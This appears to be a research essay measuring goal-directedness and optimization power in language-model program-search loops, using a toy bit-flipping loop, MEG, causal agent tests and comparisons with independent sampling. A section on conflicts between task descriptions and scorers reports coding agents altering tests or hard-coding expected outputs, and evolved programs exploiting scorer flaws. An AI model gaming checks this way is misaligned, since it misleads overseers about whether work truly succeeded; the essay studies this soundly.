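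The table also illustrates MacDermott and colleagues' point about distribution shift. MEG describes behavior only in the situations the system actually encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. Pooling the three parents above with equal weights gives the informed proposer a score of 0.23, which is less than the 0.29 average of the separate values because a single β has to fit all three.

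In a real loop, the parents keep changing. Zhang and colleagues found that new best scores came mostly in early generations. As improvements get scarcer, the toy proposer's MEG rises only because its success rate stays at 80%. A real proposer's success rate would probably fall, so its MEG could rise or fall, and a measurement from the first hundred cycles might not hold for the last hundred.

### A temperature setting that controls goal-directedness

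FunSearch picks a cluster of programs using the same formula as π_β, with β = 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. No other description can predict this choice better than the goal "pick a high-scoring cluster". The choice's MEG depends only on the temperature and the available scores.

Suppose an island has three clusters, with scores of 1, 2 and 3. The choice among them has a MEG of 0.27 nats at *T* = 1 and 0.66 nats at *T* = 0.5, and its MEG approaches ln 3, or 1.10 nats, as *T* approaches zero. With these scores, the selection rule would gradually become more goal-directed as FunSearch lowers *T*, then suddenly less so each time *T* resets.

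A developer can set MEG anywhere between zero and the maximum by changing only one number in the rule, which is a good reason not to read too much into a high value.

Looking at one choice also misses any later benefit. Building on a weaker program lowers the rule's MEG toward the next parent's score, but it may help the run reach a higher final score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system is at least as goal-directed toward an intermediate state as toward a later outcome if the state contains everything about a choice that matters for that outcome and the observer allows any utility function over the state.

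In a standard loop, the database is such a state, because a choice can affect later cycles only through the database. In principle, an observer could therefore look for the loop's goal in the next database without waiting for the final program. This would be difficult because the utility function would have to assign a value to every possible database, and that value would have to account for how useful the weaker programs might turn out to be.

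### What to measure the proposer against

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer picks. If the observer allows any utility function over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. In the toy loop, a proposer that always flips the first bit would score 1.39 toward the goal of flipping it, twice what the perfect proposer scores from 0011 toward the goal of producing a high-scoring child. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

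Using the scorer's number as the target avoids the problem, as long as the observer decides in advance that higher is better. The problem can return if the observer instead searches for whichever utility function over scores fits best. Some scorers give nearly every program a different score, so being free to choose any utility function over scores is almost the same as being free to choose any utility function over programs.

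The comparison with chance causes more trouble. Chance in the toy loop means a random flip, but for a language model it would mean a random text, which is hardly ever a working program. Suppose that one text in a million runs, and that the scorer gives 1 to any program that runs and 0 to everything else. A proposer that always writes working code would then have an MEG of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, toward the score, even though the model learned to write valid code long before the search began. The difference in MEG between a good idea and a mediocre one would be small by comparison.

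A better baseline would be the same model with no information about scores, because a model's proposals can be far from random even when it isn't responding to a score. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models modify a small program 300 times in a row without scores, and accepted every valid change. In 87% of the runs in their main experiment, the model visited fewer than 20 different program structures, while a conventional random editing method visited about 143. The models differed widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing as few as 6 different programs in a run and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning producing about 300.

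Yang and Shi (2026) used a control of this kind in *Lineage Is Memory*. In one condition of their experiments on improving prompts and code, the proposer received the task and the starting candidate but no score or examples of failures. Proposals from such a control could replace the *N* equally likely options in the short formula for MEG. The result would measure how far information about scores moves the proposer toward higher scores, which is closer to what we want to know about a search loop, though it would no longer be MEG as MacDermott and colleagues define it. Yang and Shi ran their control only from the starting candidate, and a loop would need one for each parent.

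### The data a real measurement would need

The selection rule is the easiest part to measure because its code gives the exact probability of each choice. The observer needs only the database's contents and scores at the time of each choice.

To measure the proposer, the observer needs the full prompt for each call and the score of the returned program. One proposal per prompt is enough for an average over a long run. The baseline requires many extra proposals, because the observer has to estimate separately for each prompt what a proposer without score information would have achieved. MacDermott and colleagues note that logs of past behavior aren't enough to compute MEG, since the observer must be able to try other policies in the same environment. This is unusually easy in search loops, because the scorer will run any program.

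Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) released much of what is needed with *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* Their dataset covers 121 runs of four search systems and includes 10,672 programs, the prompts and scores, a record of which program came from which, and the means to rerun the scorers. They also chose 36 cases in which a program had set a new best score for its run, and gave a model the same prompt ten more times in each case. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. Estimating the proposer's average score from the record-setting programs alone would therefore give too high a figure.

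Ten proposals are too few to measure MEG for one prompt. About 11% of the time, at least eight of a blind proposer's ten flips from 0011 are of the same kind (improving or worsening), which would make it appear at least as goal-directed as the informed proposer. Chance variation can only raise the blind proposer's score, because MEG can't be negative and the observer fits β to the same ten flips. With a hundred flips, the blind proposer would practically never score as high as the informed one.

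The observer must also decide what score to give a failed program. In one of Pelleriti and colleagues' circle-packing cases, half of the repeated proposals failed when the scorer ran them. Counting those failures as zeros would give half the average that leaving them out would.

Measuring the whole loop over a full run is much harder. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and think MEG may be impossible to compute for systems with very many states. A loop's state is its database, and even the toy's sixteen programs could form 65,536 databases. Xu and Rivera designed their measure to be easier to compute, but their classifier has to be trained on policies whose origin is already known. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 small decision problems, solved half to get optimal policies and used random policies for the rest. Nobody has a comparable collection of search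 loops to train on.

Even with all of this data, MEG, like the agent-or-device test, would not show whether the informed proposer flips zeros because of its prompt or would flip them anyway. The proposer gets 0.19 in both cases.

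## Which parts would change their behavior if the scorer rewarded something else?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm sets its price to make a profit, and it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. For a search loop, the obvious version of this test is to replace the scorer, say with one that counts zeros instead of ones, and see which parts of the loop behave differently.

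### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their procedure with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it chooses left.

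The model has three object-level variables, which take a value in each trial: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

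A mechanism intervention changes one of these mechanisms in a way that lets the system adapt. Moving the cheese for hundreds of trials counts because the mouse can learn about the change, but moving it without warning in a single trial doesn't. If the cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn will switch. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

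The mouse's decision rule thus depends on both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters only because of the cheese. If someone handed out cheese at random, wherever the mouse stood, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice. Kenton and colleagues capture this difference with the idea of a terminal edge. An edge from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if both of these hold:

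- *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s mechanism when *W* no longer affects any other variable.
- *V*'s mechanism stops responding when *V* no longer affects any other variable.

The edge from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule is terminal because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. If the mouse's choice didn't affect its position, the mouse would stop adapting to where the cheese was.

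One algorithm finds these edges by experiment. It holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and draws an edge if the other changes too. It then checks which edges between mechanisms are terminal. A second algorithm uses the result to identify the agents. It labels a variable a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal edge and a utility if its mechanism sends one, and it assigns variables connected by terminal edges to the same agent. In the example, the choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither.

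### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms find the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent chooses optimally, whatever the mechanisms are.
- An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks the same one.
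- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Real search loops violate the assumption of optimal choice. Most FunSearch runs, for example, did not find the record cap set. The algorithms can still identify decisions under weaker conditions, but Kenton and colleagues warn that doing so may produce false positives.

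Because of the fourth assumption, the theorem guarantees only that the procedure finds the decisions if nothing else adapts in this way. It doesn't show that everything that adapts in this way is making decisions, so someone who thinks a search loop adapts without deciding anything can accept the whole proof.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and finished programs

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

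Kenton and colleagues reach a similar verdict on reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a policy to earn more reward. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a changed environment. After training, the frozen policy generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it is generally not an agent on its own. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

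In a search loop, the final program is the closest match to the frozen policy. The string 1111 stays the same if the scorer later changes, although the loop would have produced a different string under a different scorer. Real programs can be exceptions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve mostly evolves programs that search for mathematical constructions within a time limit. If such a program uses the objective while it runs, changing the objective would change its constructions even if its code stayed the same.

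The proposer is frozen in the standard design, so replacing the scorer can't change its weights. Some newer systems train the proposer during the search. One is EvoTune, which *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) introduces as a combination of evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. In that design, a different scorer would lead to different weights, and the proposer together with its training would be an agent for the same reason that reinforcement learning is.

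### A scorer that counts zeros

In the toy loop, the blind proposer fails the test because it picks a bit at random whatever the scorer counts. The selection rule also fails, because it keeps the higher number both before and after the change. Like the thermostat, it would do so even if lower numbers were better, for example if the scorer started counting errors.

The experiment shows whether the rule compares the scorer's numbers or counts the ones itself, which ten choices under one scorer could not show. Under the new scorer, a rule that compares the numbers keeps 0001 over 0011, while a rule that counts the ones would keep 0011.

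The loop built from these two unresponsive parts does change. It ends at 1111 under the old scorer and at 0000 under the new one. The proposer affects how quickly it gets there:

| Proposer | Scorer counts ones | Scorer counts zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1111 after 6 proposals | 0000 after 6 proposals |
| Informed, adapts to the scorer | 1111 after 2.5 | 0000 after 2.5 |
| Informed, adds ones out of habit | 1111 after 2.5 | 0000 after 10 |
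| Always adds a one | 1111 after 2 | Never leaves 0011 |

These are averages for runs that start at 0011. The blind proposer needs two proposals on average for the first improvement, because half the possible flips are improvements, and four for the next, because only one in four is. The habitual proposer adds a one 80% of the time under either scorer, so when the scorer counts zeros, only one proposal in five is an improvement and the loop adapts more slowly than it does with the blind proposer. With the proposer that always adds a one, the loop makes no progress because the selection rule rejects every proposal. A loop can adapt to a new scorer even when its proposer does not, but only if the proposer sometimes makes changes that the new scorer rewards.

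All four loops technically pass the test for a link between the scorer and the final program. Even the loop that never leaves 0011 passes, because its final program is no longer 1111. MacDermott and colleagues criticize the method for giving only a yes-or-no verdict and for requiring someone to label by hand which variables are mechanisms. Here, a loop that reaches the new best program in 2.5 proposals gets the same verdict as one that never reaches it.

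We can check whether the link is terminal in the loop with the blind proposer by treating a whole run as one trial with two object-level variables, the final program and its score. The final program's mechanism is the proportion of runs that end at each of the sixteen programs, and the score's mechanism is the scorer.

The final score affects nothing else in this model, so the link meets the first condition. To check the other condition, we need scorers that ignore the program. Suppose one scorer gives every program a 1 and another gives every program a 4. Parent and child never tied before, but now they always do, so the loop needs a rule for ties. If ties go to the parent, every run stays at 0011 under both scorers. The final program no longer responds to the change of scorer, so the link is terminal. By this test, the final program is the loop's decision and the score is its utility.

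The loop passes as long as the scorer always gives the same program the same number. It would fail with a scorer that returns random numbers. That scorer also ignores the program, but the loop would wander among the sixteen programs instead of staying at 0011, so it would be responding to a change in a score it couldn't influence. An ideal agent would not do that, because all its decision rules would be equally good and it would always pick the same one.

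The timing of the change also matters. Suppose the scorer starts counting zeros when the loop has already reached 1111 and stored it with a score of 4. Every child of 1111 now scores 1, so the selection rule rejects them all, and the loop keeps 1111 until someone rescores it. Real loops that reuse stored evaluations of parents, such as the one Yang and Shi built, could get stuck in the same way. To give such a loop a chance to adapt, an experimenter has to restart the run or rescore the stored programs.

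### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues also consider a system in which the number of agents depends on how detailed the description is. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses an action using those predictions. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility increases as that prediction gets closer to the actual reward.

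If the actions start to have different effects, the critic changes its predictions. The actor responds only to the critic, so if an experimenter holds the critic's behavior fixed, the actor behaves as before. The algorithms find two agents with different utilities. In a coarser model that includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the algorithms find one agent that pursues the reward.

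Kenton and colleagues use the example to warn against modeling the critic as an agent but the actor as a mere mechanism. A standard analysis of that model would imply that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. They consider this plainly wrong, because the actor and critic together do try to influence both.

In the toy loop with the blind proposer, a more extreme case, whether the model contains an agent depends on which variables it includes. A detailed model with a separate variable for every proposal, score and selection contains no agent, because no part changes its rule when another part's rule changes, but the coarse model of the whole run does contain one. The selection rule relies on the scorer somewhat as the actor relies on the critic, except that the scorer is fixed code and does not learn.

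If the proposer does adapt to the scorer, the detailed model contains at least one agent. But Kenton and colleagues show that their algorithm can't separate agents that share a utility. In their example, it identifies a human and a robot that both pursue the human's preferences as a single agent. If the selection rule also adapted to the same score as the proposer, the algorithm would identify the two as a single agent, whether or not they were one.

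### What would count as adaptation by a language model?

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, write a language model's next proposal as *q*(*θ*, *c*), where *θ* is the frozen weights and *c* is the context, which contains earlier candidates and their results. Feedback changes *c*, but it can't change how the model maps *c* to a proposal. If a proposer's decision rule is the whole function from prompts to programs, no experiment is needed to show that every frozen proposer fails the test.

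Kenton and colleagues' own treatment of a simple learning algorithm suggests a less strict reading. The algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward, so its second choice depends on its first reward. They count this history as part of the decision rule, so the rule changes when the rewards do. By analogy, the proposer's decision rule is how it responds to a given parent after the prompt has supplied scores from earlier cycles. This reading makes no difference for the selection rule, because earlier scores never change how it compares two numbers.

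Scores can reach the proposer only through the prompt. According to *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), a typical prompt today shows both scores and their recent changes. FunSearch's prompt contains less, but it lists two programs from lower to higher score, and that order can still reveal a new objective. If the scorer counts ones, 0001 comes before 0011, and a proposer that continues the trend writes 0111. If the scorer counts zeros, the order is reversed, and continuing the trend leads to 0000.

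The test has to give the proposer the same parent programs under both scorers. Otherwise, the new scorer changes which parents the selection rule picks, and even a proposer that only makes small random edits will produce different children. The same problem affects comparisons between search and repeated prompting. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolves programs for managing mobile networks, the search kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. The search could have done better just because it gave the model better programs to edit.

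### When the prompt states the new objective

Suppose the user changes the scorer to count zeros and rewrites the task description to ask for zeros. Kenton and colleagues accept telling a person about a change as a way to let that person adapt, so telling a language model seems acceptable too.

The task description can make a large difference to an agent's score. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on optimization problems in which the agent is given the value of each candidate but not the formula behind it. On six practical tasks, such as tuning a database or laying out a chip, the average score fell from 0.595 to 0.465 when the description didn't identify the task or its variables. Adding detailed expert knowledge to the full description didn't help, with an average of 0.569. These agents could write and run code before each proposal,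 so a proposer that answers in a single call might make less use of the same text.

Models also sometimes ignore a stated requirement. Redko and colleagues asked models for kernels (small programs for graphics processors) suited to particular input sizes. The models used much the same generic settings for every size, even though those settings weren't the best for all of them.

A proposer could follow the description perfectly without adapting to the scorer. In the toy loop, such a proposer would start adding zeros as soon as the user asked for them, even if the scorer still counted ones. Kenton and colleagues' procedure changes one thing at a time, so it would show that the description caused this response.

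### When only the scores reveal it

Now suppose the description says only to improve the program. Some experiments suggest that language models make little use of results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had models choose which genes to switch off in simulated experiments, 128 at a time for five rounds. The models saw the true results in one version and results shuffled among the genes in another. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 relevant genes with the true results and 54 with the shuffled ones. It apparently chose genes from what it already knew, much as the habitual proposer adds ones.

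Newer models seem to make better use of earlier results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which uses similar gene experiments, every language model tested found fewer relevant genes without the results of earlier rounds. But in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) replayed 36 protein experiments and found no detectable advantage in giving a model repeated feedback over asking it for one recommendation at the start.

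A model can infer a lot from gene names before it sees any results. Redko and colleagues removed most of this advantage by having models search for the lowest value of an unknown function. The models saw only the search limits and their own earlier guesses and the resulting values. On 100 randomly constructed functions with many low points, the three models beat CMA-ES, a standard numerical method, 82 times on average. On 100 functions based on physical systems, where the lowest point was harder to find, they won only 40 times. Their success on the random functions would be hard to explain if they had ignored the values.

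In a smaller test, Redko and colleagues gave models ten random points and asked for five more. The next guess was always closer to the best point so far than to the latest one. This shows that the models responded to the values, but staying near the best point adds little in a search loop, where the selection rule already supplies good parents. The proposer also has to find a promising direction from those parents.

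Yang and Shi ran experiments that are closer to program search. They withheld rules that a good prompt or program would need and let the proposer discover them through feedback. In the cleanest comparison, every proposal started from the same initial candidate. Across the five tasks with the most room for improvement, the best candidate averaged 34% accuracy without feedback and 51% with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a similar gain, from 46% to 64%.

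The feedback included up to four failed examples with the correct answers or grading rules, so the model could have improved by copying them and ignoring the score. One programming task suggests that the examples mattered more than the score. The program had to read durations written in several formats, but the four examples covered only some of them. The model concentrated on those formats and mostly stopped handling the others, and accuracy fell from 63% to 56%.

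Yang and Shi didn't test a version with only the score. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) reports that the performance of a system for drawing data plots fell from 59.85 to 54.30 when the model received only a number, but this comparison doesn't show how the model would have done without the number.

I think current models would probably adapt to a new scorer if the prompt showed them enough scored programs and the pattern was simple. The best evidence is Redko and colleagues' tests on random functions. But the models in those tests proposed points on a graph and saw every earlier result, while a proposer in a standard loop has to write a program after seeing only a few others.

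### When the description and the scores conflict

The most revealing case is a conflict between the description and the scorer. If the description specifies ones but the scorer counts zeros, a proposer will add ones if it follows the description and zeros if it follows the scores.

Something like this happens whenever the scorer fails to capture what the user wants. Users of AlphaEvolve often run into such failures, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. One user described a program that defined a new type of list and changed what the list's "length" meant. The loop would keep such a trick even if the proposer had produced it by accident, so the example doesn't show that the proposer put the score ahead of the instructions.

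*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) documents two such failures in a search for ways to save memory in language models. In one, the scorer never checked that a program kept to its memory limit. In the other, a program scored higher because the search had changed code that was supposed to stay fixed. The default prompt did not mention the markers that separate fixed code from editable code, so the second failure is not clear evidence that the proposer put the score ahead of an instruction it had seen.

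The evidence from coding agents is more direct. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that gives agents a task description and tests that contradict it, and reports that the agents commonly alter the tests or hard-code the expected outputs instead of pointing out the contradiction. These agents can read the tests, though, while a proposer usually sees only the scores.

Chen and colleagues created a milder conflict. They built problems with twelve variables, only four of which mattered, and told the agent which four they were and how the function behaved around them. These hints raised the average score from 0.685 to 0.872. When the researchers named the wrong variables, the score fell to 0.682. The agent had therefore not fully corrected the false hints from its results, but it did about as well as with no hints, which suggests that it wasn't following them blindly either.

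### An experiment that would separate habit from adaptation

An experimenter could test what a proposer responds to by changing the description and the scores independently in prompts from an existing run, while keeping the programs the same. The dataset that Pelleriti and colleagues released contains suitable prompts. *PINNForge* (2026), a system that designs neural networks for physics problems, uses a related control that hides scores and rankings from the model but leaves earlier candidates visible.

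The toy loop shows what to look for. This table gives the share of proposals from 0011 that would add a one, assuming that each proposer does what it favors 80% of the time and picks at random when it has nothing to follow:

| Description asks for | Scores reward | Habit of adding ones | Follows the description | Follows the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | Ones | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Zeros | Zeros | 80% | 20% | 20% |
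| Only "improve" | Zeros | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Ones | Zeros | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Zeros | Ones | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In the first row, which is the ordinary setup, all three proposers look alike, so the agent-or-device test and MEG couldn't tell them apart. The rows with a conflict show whether a proposer follows the description or the scores, and the row without a stated objective shows whether the scores alone are enough to guide it. A real proposer might follow both the description and the scores to some extent, and its percentages would fall in between.

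With real programs, reversing the score would often make the task trivial, since a program that finds a tiny cap set is easy to write. Two objectives of similar difficulty would work better, such as making the same program faster or reducing its memory use. The experimenter would score all the earlier programs under both objectives, then give each prompt the scores and program order for its objective. If the objective is too easy to guess from the code, even the version without a description won't show whether the model used the scores.

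Tests should also vary the number of scored programs in the prompt. Two scores may be too few for a proposer to infer what the scorer rewards, so failing to respond to fifty is stronger evidence that it is following a fixed pattern.

A last control would test the other half of the terminal-edge definition. The experimenter would tell the model that the score no longer depends on the program, then show it prompts in which every program has the same score, low in some and high in others. A proposer that adapts only to raise the score should respond the same way to both. If it rewrites the whole program when the scores are low and makes small edits when they are high, it is reacting to the number itself, even though nothing it writes can change that number.

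## How much of the optimization comes from the proposer and how much from selection?

A search loop can find an excellent program even if its proposer ignores the scores, because the selection rule favors high-scoring programs. To separate the two contributions, we first need to measure how much optimization took place. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring it from the result alone, by how improbable a result at least that good would have been without optimization.

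### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The observer ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and counts those that rank at least as high as the one the system reached. Dividing this count by the total number of outcomes gives a fraction, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the optimization power in bits. Each extra bit means the fraction is half as large.

In the toy loop, only one of the sixteen programs scores 4, so reaching 1111 takes −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits of optimization. Five programs score at least 3, so reaching a score of 3 takes −log₂(5/16), or about 1.7 bits. Even the starting program, 0011, has −log₂(11/16), or about 0.5 bits, because eleven of the sixteen programs score at least as high as it does.

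The measure depends only on how the scorer ranks outcomes, so reaching 1111 would still take 4 bits if the scorer gave it a million points. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats this as a weakness, since a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best should count for more than one that is barely better than the worst. The post tries weighting outcomes by how far their utility exceeds the worst possible outcome's. But adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can then make the measure arbitrarily low, and the post offers no replacement.

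It is easier to fix the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action. The optimization power of an outcome *x* is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the probability under the default distribution. If every outcome is equally likely by default, this is the same as counting.

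### The baseline divides the credit

Suppose a toy loop has reached 1111 after six proposals. One possible baseline is a random choice among the sixteen programs. Another is the program the same proposer would have reached from 0011 if the selection rule had kept every child.

| Baseline | Chance of ending at 1111 | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| A random program | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| Six blind flips, every child kept | 1/8 | 3 bits |
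| Six informed flips, every child kept | 74% | 0.43 bits |
| Six perfect flips, every child kept | 100% | 0 bits |

The final program is the same in every row. With the informed proposer, selection accounts for 0.43 of the 4 bits, and the proposer and its starting point account for the other 3.57. With the blind proposer, selection accounts for 3 bits. The remaining bit comes from the starting point, because an even number of flips from 0011 can reach only eight of the sixteen programs.

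For a language model, the corresponding choice of baseline is between random text and the model's own output. Suppose again that one random text in a million is a working program. With random text as the baseline, any program that runs gets at least 19.9 bits, even if it scores badly, and those bits come from the proposer before any selection. Working programs are probably far rarer than one in a million, so the proposer's real share would be larger. If the baseline is the model's own output in response to the task description, the proposer's ability to write code adds no bits, and only selection and feedback can add any.

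People switch between these baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that humans give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would rarely find it. A programmer reading AlphaEvolve's output will likewise take correct syntax for granted. Yudkowsky also observes that building the chess computer Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, although the machine had to work out each game separately. Similarly, we could credit a proposer's 19.9 bits to the training that taught it to program.

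Four of 140 FunSearch runs found the record cap set. If the baseline is a whole run, even that result counts as only 5.1 bits of optimization (−log₂(4/140)).

A badly chosen baseline can also hide the loop's contribution. *EvoFlux* (2026) evolves sequences of tool calls for small language models. In one comparison, the loop scored 3.94, while the best of 18 candidates drawn at random from its own pool scored 3.91. With a different model and 14 candidates, the scores were 2.45 and 2.39. These small gaps understate the loop's contribution because the loop had produced the pool by building new candidates on earlier ones, so the baseline already included most of the benefit of feedback. *EvoFlux* notes that the comparison does not measure how the loop would do against independently generated candidates.

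The dependence on a baseline bothers some people. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that knowing more about a system shouldn't make it less of an optimizer, yet someone who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up won't be surprised by the result. The reply was that the measure is how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Herrmann pointed out that the target often counts as narrow only on the assumption that there is no agent, so he doubts that narrowness can define an optimizing system.

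Search loops partly avoid this problem because an experimenter can turn off the feedback, run the same model with the same scorer, and measure the default probability as a frequency. The experimenter still has to choose what to turn off, and that choice determines which part of the loop is credited with the optimization.

### The best of n independent samples

The loop's memory is the simplest part to turn off. The proposer then answers the same prompt *n* times with no access to earlier programs, and the selection rule keeps the best answer. If we use the proposer's output as the baseline and no two samples tie, we can calculate the average optimization power without knowing anything about the task.

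For each sample, let *u* be the chance that a new sample would be at least as good. A tenth of all samples fall in the top tenth, a hundredth in the top hundredth, and so on, so *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best sample has the smallest *u*, and its optimization power is −log₂ *u*.

In natural logarithms, −ln *u* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The largest of *n* such values has an average of

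1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577.

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

average optimization power ≈ log₂ n + 0.83.

| Independent samples | Average optimization power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits |
| 10 | 4.2 bits |
| 200 | 8.5 bits |
| 8,000 | 13.8 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits |

The approximation is poor for a single sample, so the first row uses the exact sum. A single sample gets 1.4 bits on average without any selection, because a random result is usually better than some of the alternatives. About one in eight sets of 8,000 samples exceeds the average by two bits or more by chance, so a single good run is weak evidence that feedback contributed anything.

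Doubling the number of samples always adds one bit, but how much that bit raises the best score depends on the task. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* proves that the average best score grows no faster than the logarithm of *n* unless the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely high ones are unusually common. For scores that follow a bell curve, the average best is at most √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 8,000 samples to a million raises that limit only from 4.2 to 5.3. The essay suggests that refining earlier proposals might do better than starting from scratch each time.

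The toy loop shows how large the difference can be. A proposer without memory always starts from 0011 and flips one bit, so it never scores above 3, however many samples it gets. The loop with the blind proposer reaches 1111 because it builds on its earlier improvement. Its optimization power in reaching 1111 is infinite when measured against the proposer without memory.

Any average gain beyond log₂ *n* + 0.83 therefore measures what feedback adds. But the blind proposer produces such a gain without responding to scores. A large gain is therefore evidence that the loop's memory is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model learns anything from the scores. We also can't assign the gain to the proposer or selection alone, because it requires both a selection rule that passes on good programs and a proposer that can improve them.

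### Search loops against independent sampling

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source search loops (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks. Three came from computer systems: scheduling requests to a language-model server, planning a data broadcast and scheduling transactions. The other two were circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. GPT-5 mini was the proposer. On each task, each loop made 40 independent runs (called seeds) of 200 proposals, for a total of 8,000 per loop. As a reference, the paper used the best of *N* programs that the model wrote without evolution.

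Independent runs share no memory, so keeping the best of forty runs is the same kind of selection as keeping the best of forty samples. By the formula, it yields about 6.2 bits relative to a single run. Feedback operates only within a run, so if a loop does better with a few long runs than with many short ones, its feedback is still helping late in the run.

Oved and colleagues found that the best way to divide a budget among runs depended on the loop, the task and the size of the budget. On the server task with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals each, whereas OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. With the full budget, EvoX reached its best expected score with 32 runs of 60 proposals. On the broadcast task, EvoX ranked last among the loops when each had one run and first when each had forty. A single long run is therefore a poor guide to how much a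 loop's feedback contributes.

A follow-up paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), compared the loops with 8,000 independent samples using the same number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). A loop's prompt is long because it contains earlier programs, so each proposal used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. Comparing equal numbers of proposals and samples therefore gives sampling too few attempts. By the formula, 5.7 times as many attempts would add 2.5 bits to sampling's result.

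After Oved and colleagues equalized cost and removed programs that exploited flaws in the scorers, the loops beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of loop and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, they beat it by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolution largely vanishes. But equalizing cost contributed little to this, since it reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%, so most of the leads were already small.

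A small lead in points can still be a large lead in bits, where each doubling of the number of samples is worth one bit. Oved and colleagues report how much the last doubling raised the best sampled score. If we assume that every further doubling would raise it by the same percentage, we can estimate how many more doublings sampling would need to catch up with the loops.

| Task | Gain from the last doubling | Loops' lead at equal cost | Doublings needed to catch up |
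|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.37% | 23% to 28% | 15 to 18 |
| Transactions | 0.44% | 2% to 4% | 5 to 9 |
| Broadcast | 3.63% | −1% to 5% | 0 to 1 |
| Server | 0.38% | About 0% | 0 to 1 |
| Circle packing | 0.00% | 1% to 4% | No estimate |

On the Heilbronn problem, fifteen doublings of 8,000 samples is about 260 million samples. Matching the 4% lead on the transactions task would take about four million samples, so feedback contributes substantially there. In circle packing, sampling had stopped improving, so the lead could be worth any number of bits. Only the broadcast and server tasks clearly support the view that feedback adds almost nothing. These rough estimates are based on a single doubling and are more likely to be too low than too high, because the gain usually shrinks as the number of samples grows.

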